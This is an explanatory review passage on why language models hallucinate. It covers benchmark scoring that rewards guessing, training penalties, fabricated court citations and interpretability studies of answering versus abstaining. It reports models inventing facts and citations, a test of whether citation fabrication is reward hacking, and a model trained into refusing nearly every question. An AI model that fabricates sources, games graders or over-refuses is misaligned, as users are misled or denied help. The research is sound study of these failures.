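A model can also state a false fact while reasoning even though it gives the correct one when asked directly. Hu and colleagues call this a context-sensitive factual hallucination. They looked for it in two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B, one of which writes long reasoning traces, using 2,500 problems from a training dataset for mathematical reasoning.

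For each wrong answer, a larger model found the step where the reasoning went wrong and labelled the error as either a conflict with the context or a false fact. It then turned each false fact into a question and put it to the small model without the surrounding reasoning. If the small model got this question wrong too, the error counted as a gap in knowledge; otherwise, it counted as a failure to use knowledge the model had.

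The table shows how Qwen3-4B-Instruct's 2,500 answers divide, according to two different judges.

| Judge | Correct | Conflict with context | Gap in knowledge | Known fact misstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 66.3% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.4% | 10.2% | 4.4% | 21.0% |

The first judge classified 68% of the errors as misstatements of known facts, and the second classified 59% that way. Gaps in knowledge caused only about one error in nine or one in eight, and an even smaller share in the version that writes long traces.

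These shares probably overstate the influence of the context, because a model may recall a fact correctly most of the time but not always. Suppose it answers a certain question correctly in 70% of attempts, whether or not other reasoning precedes it. When it gets the answer wrong in a trace, it will still answer correctly 70% of the time when asked the question separately. The procedure would then attribute a chance error to the context. Asking each separate question many times, and comparing the results with many continuations of the same trace, would distinguish the effect of context from chance.

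The categories also have no place for slips in calculation, so the judge had to count each one as either a conflict or a false fact. These slips would often disappear when the model repeated the step in isolation.

Hu and colleagues support their claim with a second experiment, in which they added conditions from the same field that didn't affect the solution. Accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 89.7% to 75.1% for the instruct version and from 94.8% to 81.5% for the reasoning version. This confirms earlier findings that irrelevant text can lower accuracy, but it doesn't show that the models misstated facts they knew.

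If a model has the right fact but misstates it, its other attempts at the same problem can reveal the error. Hu and colleagues used this in training. The model attempted each problem eight times and compared every step with the other attempts. Training favoured steps that the other attempts supported, especially those attempts that reached the right answer. Answers that misstated a known fact fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all answers, while gaps in knowledge hardly changed. The method can't remove a false fact that appears in every attempt, because no other attempt contradicts it. It was tested only on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the proportions may differ in larger ones.

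### Fabricated citations in court

Lawyers have filed documents citing court decisions that a chatbot invented. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, the court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

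The count doesn't measure how often chatbots invent citations. It leaves out fabrications that nobody found, and it depends on how many lawyers use chatbots, how many check the results, and how often a judge or an opponent notices a fabrication. It could therefore have grown eightfold in a year even while the models were improving.

A fabricated legal citation is persuasive because it is specific. It gives the names of two parties, a court and a year in the right format, and readers normally take such details as a sign that somebody looked the case up. It is still easier to expose than most inventions, because a search of a legal database shows whether the case exists. An invented quotation from a real case takes longer to detect, because somebody has to read the decision.

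Other professions have the same problem. Deloitte Australia refunded part of the roughly A$440,000 price of a government report after readers found invented academic references and a made-up quotation in it. Voss also cites research by the firm First Page Sage, in which the three lowest-ranked AI platforms made errors in their citations more often than in their answers, so a citation from those platforms was a poor reason to trust a claim.

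In these cases the people who submitted the documents bore the consequences, but a court has since held a developer responsible. In May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich ruled that Google was directly liable for harmful false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, because the claims are Google's own statements, not search results it merely displays.

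## How training and scoring reward guessing

Developers train models not to invent facts, yet even the newest ones still do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, offer an explanation that *Nature* published in April. Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI. Their argument has five premises:

1. Pretraining makes a model imitate how often different statements occur in its training text.
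2. Such a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid.
3. Training text doesn't contain enough information to learn some facts, so the model can't avoid misjudging statements about them.
4. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.
5. Developers select and adjust models according to those tests.

The first three premises explain why a newly pretrained model, called a base model, invents facts. The other two explain why later training fails to stop it.

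### Judging statements and producing them

The second premise compares writing with an easier task, the is-it-valid problem, in which a program labels one statement at a time as valid or erroneous. Half the statements come from the training text, which is assumed to be free of errors. The other half are drawn at random from a set *E* of plausible falsehoods.

Any language model can do this task. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

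err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

- err is the probability that the model produces an error when it writes.
- err_iiv is the share of statements it mislabels in the is-it-valid problem.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. For a birthday, the valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", and there are 364 wrong dates, so this term is only about 0.5%.
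- δ measures how far the model departs from its training text. It is the difference between the total probability that the model and the text give to statements above the threshold.

The table applies the bound to three hypothetical models asked for one person's birthday. The text always gives the right date.

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Minimum error rate from the bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
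| Always gives the right date | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |
| Picks any of 365 dates at random | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |

The third model has no more information than the second, but it makes no errors because it doesn't imitate the text, which always gives a date. The first premise matters because the bound guarantees errors only if δ is small.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it sees. If the model gives statements above the threshold too much total probability, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training hasn't yet reached a minimum of the loss. δ is the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor, so it is zero at a minimum.

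Kalai and colleagues call this a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is usually called calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. By that standard, the model that says "I don't know" could be perfectly calibrated, although its δ is 1. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model that admits what it doesn't know, but it shows that such a model has to stop imitating its training text.

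In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They note that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator, could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to the rest. They also reproduce measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, so the bound may not constrain a finished chatbot at all.

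### Facts that appear once

A model can learn the patterns of grammar from examples, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For facts like this, the theorem gives a simple estimate of how often a base model invents answers. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* derives the estimate in three steps.

The probability that a new question will concern something the training data never mentioned is roughly the share of training examples that appear exactly once, an estimate Alan Turing devised. If 20% of birthday statements in the training data concern people mentioned only once, about 20% of new birthday questions will concern people not mentioned at all.

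Second, a model can't judge answers about an unmentioned person better than chance. Suppose it labels a fraction *q* of all dates valid. It wrongly rejects the right date with probability 1 − *q* and wrongly accepts a false date with probability *q*. Since half the test statements are valid, its error rate is (1 − *q*)/2 + *q*/2 = 1/2, whatever *q* is.

Third, the model therefore mislabels at least about half of 20%, or 10%, of the statements in the is-it-valid problem. Doubling this gives an error rate of at least about 20%. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

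err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the singleton rate (the share of examples that appear once), *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with *N* is large for small collections. With a million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the bound guarantees an error rate of only about 8%, even if δ is zero. With 100 million examples it guarantees about 18%.

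The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If 200 of 1,000 statements concern people mentioned once and the other 800 concern 50 celebrities, the singleton rate is 20%, but 80% of the people appear only once. The model won't necessarily get the once-mentioned birthdays wrong, since it may have memorised them. The estimate also assumes that users ask about people as often as the text mentions them. Users who ask mostly about obscure people would get more invented answers.

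For facts that appear many times, such as national capitals, the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing, but models rarely get these facts wrong. Published books and articles also tend to appear many times, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a neural network represents titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but it means the singleton rate alone can't predict which facts a model will invent.

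The theorem's other main case is errors from poor representation. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in fragments such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

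Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests would then give it a lower score. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades conversations on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

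Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Both answered first with no information about how the test was scored, then with an instruction to always make their best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
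| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without an instruction to guess, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but its guess rate was 97%, compared with 25% for GPT-5-mini. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its accuracy had been lower only because it abstained, even though just about one in ten of its extra guesses was right.

A penalty for wrong answers removes this advantage. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, a model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points from answering. This is above zero only if

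*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

The table shows what a model that is 60% sure should do at four penalties.

| Penalty | Answer only if more than | Expected points when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | +0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% sure | +0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.0 | Abstain |

In the comparison without instructions, any penalty above about 0.08 points would have put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini.

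The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong load limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which the prompt includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues also want existing popular tests to adopt this scoring, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test.

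### The experiment with stated scoring

Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rules would make a method for reducing hallucinations look better or worse. The model answers a question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They applied this consistency check to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

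The table gives average scores per question without and with the check. A penalty of 0 means that the score is plain accuracy.

| Model | Scoring not stated, penalty 0 | Scoring not stated, penalty 1 | Scoring stated, penalty 0 | Scoring stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
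| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the prompt didn't state how answers would be scored, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the prompt did state this, the check improved every score.

At a penalty of 0, however, part of this change comes from a different method. Abstaining gains a model nothing at that penalty, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers instead. At a penalty of 1, the check helped whether or not the prompt stated the scoring. Stating the scoring also raised all four models' scores without the check. Grok 4, for example, rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

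The models adjusted too little to the penalties. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Like any repeated questioning, the check also misses errors that a model repeats each time it is asked.

The experiment shows which kind of scoring would favour a safer method, but it doesn't test the fifth premise, that past scoring made these models guess. To test that, researchers would need to change the reward during training.

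### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Scoring rules stated in a prompt can only work as intended if models apply them. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether they do, using 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt set a threshold and gave matching credit for abstaining. In half the tests, it also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

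| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Mentioning the reply "I abstain" had a very large effect on abstention, while changing the threshold had almost none. One model already abstained on 93% of questions, so its rate could not rise much, but four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% also barely responded to higher thresholds.

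The models could have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

These are small models, and the four frontier models in the *Nature* experiment generally abstained more as the threshold rose. But *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that penalties stated in the prompt had little effect on 11 frontier models of that time, tested on school arithmetic, medical questions and graduate-level science. Even with a penalty of 100 points for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only above about 99% confidence, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and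 got more than 10% wrong.

A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon separately asked each model whether its answer was correct, converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers, and kept only answers above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. This method clearly beat the prompt with the extra line at 50%, but not at 75%. When Moon based the conversion on one set of questions and tested it on another, the results at 75% were in one case worse than always abstaining.

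### Changing the reward in training

Experiments that vary only the reward during training provide evidence that rewards cause guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. The model received 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer.

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, fewer than 2% of its answers were wrong, and it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

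A larger model trained on competition mathematics showed the same pattern. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it also cut right answers from about 89% to 63%. These results support the claim that right-or-wrong rewards teach guessing, but they concern rewards in training, not the less direct pressure of public benchmarks.

Other studies confirm the effect and show that it is hard to control. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards raised accuracy but eliminated abstention. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The reward did not help with open-ended questions, because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. But in *To Answer or to Abstain*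 (2026), a reward of only 0.05 for refusing led a search model trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time.

A model trained with one penalty for wrong answers suits only one level of risk. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated, it responded only weakly. Moon trained a model on confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at 30%. It answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, although a lower threshold should lead it to answer more. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports better control with a different training method, so the earlier failures may be due to the methods used rather than a general limit.

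### The objection that incentives can't supply grounding

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that rewarding a language model for abstaining can't help, because the model has no way to detect that it lacks a fact and can only learn "I don't know" as another pattern of words. In their view, a model represents statistical relations between words, not the world, so its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text, not whether a claim is true.

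Their remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured collection of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests and conclude that only outside checking can eliminate hallucination.

A model's probabilities can carry information about truth even though they don't measure it. The model trained on logic puzzles abstained far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones, which it could not have done without some signal of its own reliability. In Moon's experiment, models that had to answer every question were right 35% to 61% of the time. Keeping only the answers that the models rated as more than 50% likely to be correct raised accuracy to 71%.

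The objection is stronger when a model has learned a misconception repeated in its training data. Its signals may all indicate high confidence, in which case no penalty will make it abstain. An outside source can help if it covers the question. The Licensing Oracle resembles the database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe in the preprint, so both sides accept that a system can avoid false answers by abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also says hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain. Whether a general-purpose model can do this without unacceptable drawbacks is a separate question.

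### Fake citations and reward hacking

If training rewards answers that look well supported, models might learn to invent citations. This would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea experimentally in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, and registered his hypotheses and analysis before querying any model.

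The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. The 12 model checkpoints had 8 to 70 billion parameters and included base models and later versions of the same models. Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints. The table shows the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated citation.

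| Models | Plain question | Request for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base, original 12 checkpoints | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained, original 12 checkpoints | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base, all 15 checkpoints | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Post-trained, all 15 checkpoints | 35.2% | 74.9% |

Asking for citations doubled fabrication in post-trained models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it much less, so length alone can't explain the increase. Base models had low fabrication rates, but most of them rarely cited anything, so the low rates don't show that their citations are reliable. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model that did cite heavily, fabricated citations in 71.7% of its responses when asked for sources.

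The registered prediction about reward hacking failed. Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most for obscure sources, where honest answers are hard to produce and fabrication is an easy alternative. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it rose about as much for well-known sources. The original 12 checkpoints gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

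Much of the rise had also occurred by the first stage of post-training, when a model learns by copying example answers. That stage doesn't reward answers for looking well supported, so such a reward can't have directly caused that part of the rise. The model may have learned to follow instructions, and a model that follows a request for sources without being able to look them up will invent some.

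One result shows how a careless reward could make the problem worse. A simple grader that considered only surface features of citations preferred the post-trained model's response to the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, that figure fell to 52%, close to chance. The grader was rewarding the number of citations, which developers could avoid by checking whether the sources exist.

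The exact percentages are uncertain because another AI model classified most of the citations and often labelled real ones as fabricated. Naboulsi was also the only person who checked its labels by hand.

### Failures that the argument doesn't explain

Kalai and colleagues' theorem covers every kind of error but is most informative about errors involving facts missing from the training data. When o1 treated a drifting boat as one under power, it wasn't missing a fact, because the prompt included the word "drifting". The theorem implies that a model will make mistakes on such problems if it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but doesn't explain why the model ignores that word.

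In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues mention questions that differ from the training data, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. They list this "distribution shift" as an additional cause of error but do not derive how often it should occur. Their analysis does not cover distractors either, since the singleton rate of a fact has no bearing on whether a model takes the wrong number from a timetable.

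Penalties don't help much with these failures either, because a model that misreads a condition may be confident in its answer. If it is 95% sure that the boat needs 12 hours, answering has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, even with a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer. Abstaining wouldn't be the best outcome anyway, since the model could work out the answer.

The argument explains more when a question lacks a necessary condition, because right-or-wrong scoring does not reward a model for pointing out the gap. But the model must first detect the gap, which even reasoning models often fail to do.

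## What happens inside a model when it invents an answer

Right-or-wrong scoring helps explain why trained models tend to guess, but not what happens inside the network when a model answers a particular question instead of abstaining. Researchers look for that mechanism in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text.

### Reading a signal and changing it

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, small units that each output one number. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model is inventing the name it is writing.

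Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on long answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, had marked unsupported names, dates and citations. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random invented item higher than a random genuine one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On Llama-3.3-70B, a simple probe reached 0.87, and one trained together with small changes to the model reached 0.90. A method that compares the meanings of repeated answers reached 0.71. The labels were imperfect. When the researchers planted errors in a sample of texts, the labelling method found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

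A probe can show that certain activity accompanies invention, but not that the activity causes it. The probes also detected inventions in text that other models had written, which the activity of the model processing the text can't have caused.

To test whether particular internal activity causes a model to invent answers, researchers strengthen it, weaken it or switch it off while the model is running. If the model then abstains where it previously invented an answer, the activity affects that choice. A good experiment also makes random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance can alter the output. Earlier experiments of this kind identified attention heads that influence errors when distractors are present and whether the model relies on supplied text or memory.

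### The familiar-name account

Anthropic used both steps to study its October 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers built a more interpretable copy of the model from units called features, which often correspond to a single concept, such as sport. They used the copy to form hypotheses about how the model reaches an answer, then tested them by changing activity in the original model.

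According to their account, Haiku declines to answer by default because a group of "can't answer" features becomes active whatever the user asks. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow an answer. The model invents an answer when the name is familiar enough to cause this suppression but the model lacks the requested fact.

For example, the researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in the same field that Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though less so than when the model correctly answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known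 researcher, it declined without any intervention.

When the researchers did the opposite and strengthened the "known answer" features, Haiku invented an answer. It normally said it had no record of an athlete called Michael Batkin, but with the features strengthened it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

Other results fit less well. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the question about Michael Jordan. Many changes had an effect only when they were much larger than the natural activity, so Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

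The default seems to come from post-training. When Haiku only had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". The ability to recognise names may predate post-training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity in a base model that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Changing the same patterns in the chat version made it decline questions about familiar people or invent details about unfamiliar ones. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

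### Neurons that predict invention

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict false answers. They tested six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, asking each model every trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart using as few neurons as possible. The neurons that predicted a false answer, which they call H-Neurons, made up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons.

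The table shows how accurately classifiers detected false answers to new questions, using either these neurons or the same number of random ones. The last two columns cover questions about things that don't exist.

| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-Neurons | Nonexistent things, random neurons | Nonexistent things, H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% | 83.6% | 58.2% | 95.9% |
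| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% | 82.7% | 69.6% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0% | 76.9% | 56.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% | 70.1% | 50.6% | 43.1% |

Gao and colleagues tested whether the neurons play a causal role by multiplying their output by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the result is false or unsafe.

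The four tests are weaker evidence about invention than about compliance, because none of them measured how often a model invents an answer to an ordinary factual question. However, a model that accepts a false premise often has to invent details. The test with misleading documents also counts following the supplied text as a failure, even though users sometimes want the model to do that.

Gao and colleagues trace the neurons to pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models also detected false answers in the corresponding base models, and post-training had changed these neurons less than most others. This agrees with the argument that the tendency to invent answers begins in pretraining, but post-training could still change how the rest of the network uses these neurons' output.

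Two later studies limit the claim. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) replicated the detection in two models with 4 billion parameters. But in one of them, 19 of the 22 selected neurons behaved much like neurons the classifier had left out, and resampling the training data changed the selection considerably. The classifier had therefore found one useful sample of the many neurons that carry the signal, not a unique set responsible for invention.

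Switching off the selected neurons lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the effect specific to the selected neurons was small. Because Cavus and colleagues graded abstentions as wrong, the result doesn't show whether the model invented less.

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained detectors in six subject areas, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The detectors' average AUC was 0.783 within the area they were trained on but only 0.563 on a different area. Some tasks involved judging the tone of financial news or finding security flaws in code, where a wrong label isn't an invented fact. The detectors may therefore work across kinds of factual question without detecting errors in general. In Cavus and colleagues' study, a detector trained on trivia reached 0.868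 on biomedical questions, but one trained on biomedical questions reached only 0.626 on trivia.

### A circuit for answering or abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the choice to answer rather than the content of the answer. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and on three kinds of unanswerable ones: questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing.

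Just before the model writes its first token, they calculate

Δ = *z*_answer − *z*_abstain

where *z*_answer is the model's score for the most probable token that would begin an answer, and *z*_abstain is its score for the most probable token that would begin an abstention. The model leans towards answering if Δ is positive. The sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models had some internal signal that these differed, but it was still positive for 27% of them.

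Δ is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's attention heads and blocks of neurons. To find out which of these components matter, the researchers gave each one a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They tuned all the dials together to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, while pushing every dial towards 1 in one run and towards 0 in another. The circuit consists of the components whose dials did not settle at the value they were pushed towards, typically about 5% of the total.

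Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining in later ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the earlier components add 6 to Δ and the later ones subtract 3. Δ ends at +3, so the model answers even though the later components lowered Δ. Nguyen and colleagues argue that models often answer unanswerable questions for this reason.

The two groups' names oversimplify what they do. Switching off the components that favour answering mostly turned abstentions into answers, although it should have made the model abstain more. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry much of the information that distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions.

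### Whether abstaining is the default

In both the familiar-name account and the circuit study, signals for answering compete with signals for abstaining, and the model invents an answer when the abstaining signals are too weak. The two differ on which response comes first. In the familiar-name account, Haiku declines by default unless recognition suppresses that response, whereas in the circuit study, support for answering builds up first and the signals for abstaining arrive late.

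Kazei (2026) found a clearer conflict in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147. It abstained only on questions about events after its training data supposedly ended. On 153 questions about obscure older facts, it gave 102 wrong answers and never abstained. Kazei also found a feature for the opening words of a refusal but none that marked invention, and concluded that answering is this model's default.

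The missing feature is weak evidence, because the set of features came from the base version of the model and captured only about half of the variation in its activity. The pattern of abstentions is stronger evidence, and it differs between models. Llama 3.2 3B abstained on 97.5% of the questions about later events that it did not answer correctly, which is closer to Haiku's behaviour.

Post-training could explain the difference. According to Kazei, Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly, while the technical report on Qwen3 describes no such step. Haiku's "Pickleball" answer also fits this explanation, because it appeared when the model was continuing text instead of answering a user. Developers may therefore be able to change the default.

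### What the interventions cost

If internal activity affects whether a model answers, changing that activity might stop the model from inventing answers. Kazei tried this on Qwen3-1.7B by adding a pattern of activity associated with refusal just before the model began its reply. The table shows the effect on 30 questions the model had answered wrongly and 30 it had answered correctly. The strength of the added pattern is given relative to the normal size of the activity.

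| Strength | Wrong answers that became abstentions | Right answers that stayed right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 87% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 57% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 30% | 53% | 33% |

At a strength of 0.9, the intervention turned wrong answers into abstentions at the same rate as it turned right answers into wrong ones. Nearly all replies to questions the model had originally got wrong now opened like a refusal, typically with "As", but most still gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its internal activity, produced abstentions about as often. The intervention therefore seems to control how the reply starts more than whether the model gives an unsupported answer.

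Strengthening the abstention components in Nguyen and colleagues' circuit had a similar trade-off. Answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues got better results by training a small separate network to read the circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. The share of correct decisions rose from 69.2% to 81.4%, and needless abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The method also improved decisions by an average of 6.3 percentage points in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, on new sets of questions.

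Detecting invented answers may not require locating the circuit. An existing detector that uses a broader range of the model's internal activity averaged about 79% accuracy on the main tests, only two percentage points below the circuit-based detector. Both kinds of detector need access to that activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

### Reasoning models and overlooked conditions

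The closest evidence on reasoning models comes from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), which studied Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode on. The paper compared the model's activity on pairs of questions that differed in one phrase. In some pairs, one question was ambiguous, such as one that asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out without saying which version. In others, one question named something fictional.

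Adding the difference in activity to the middle layers made the model abstain more often, including on questions it should have answered. The effects were nearly the same whether thinking was on or off. A pattern taken from ambiguous questions also affected abstention on questions about fictional things, and vice versa, so the two kinds of abstention seem to share part of their mechanism.

However, this model is small, and none of these studies changed the activity of a large reasoning model. Nguyen and colleagues measure the choice to answer or abstain before the first token of a reply, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it makes that choice. It may express doubt in its trace and still give an unsupported answer, as often happens when a question lacks a condition. Nobody has yet shown that the same components control this later choice.

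These studies are mainly about invention. Itai and colleagues' ambiguous questions and Nguyen and colleagues' incomplete passages extend some of the results to questions that lack necessary information, but not to overlooked conditions. When a model overlooks a condition, as with the drifting boat, it already has the information it needs, so making it abstain wouldn't solve the problem.

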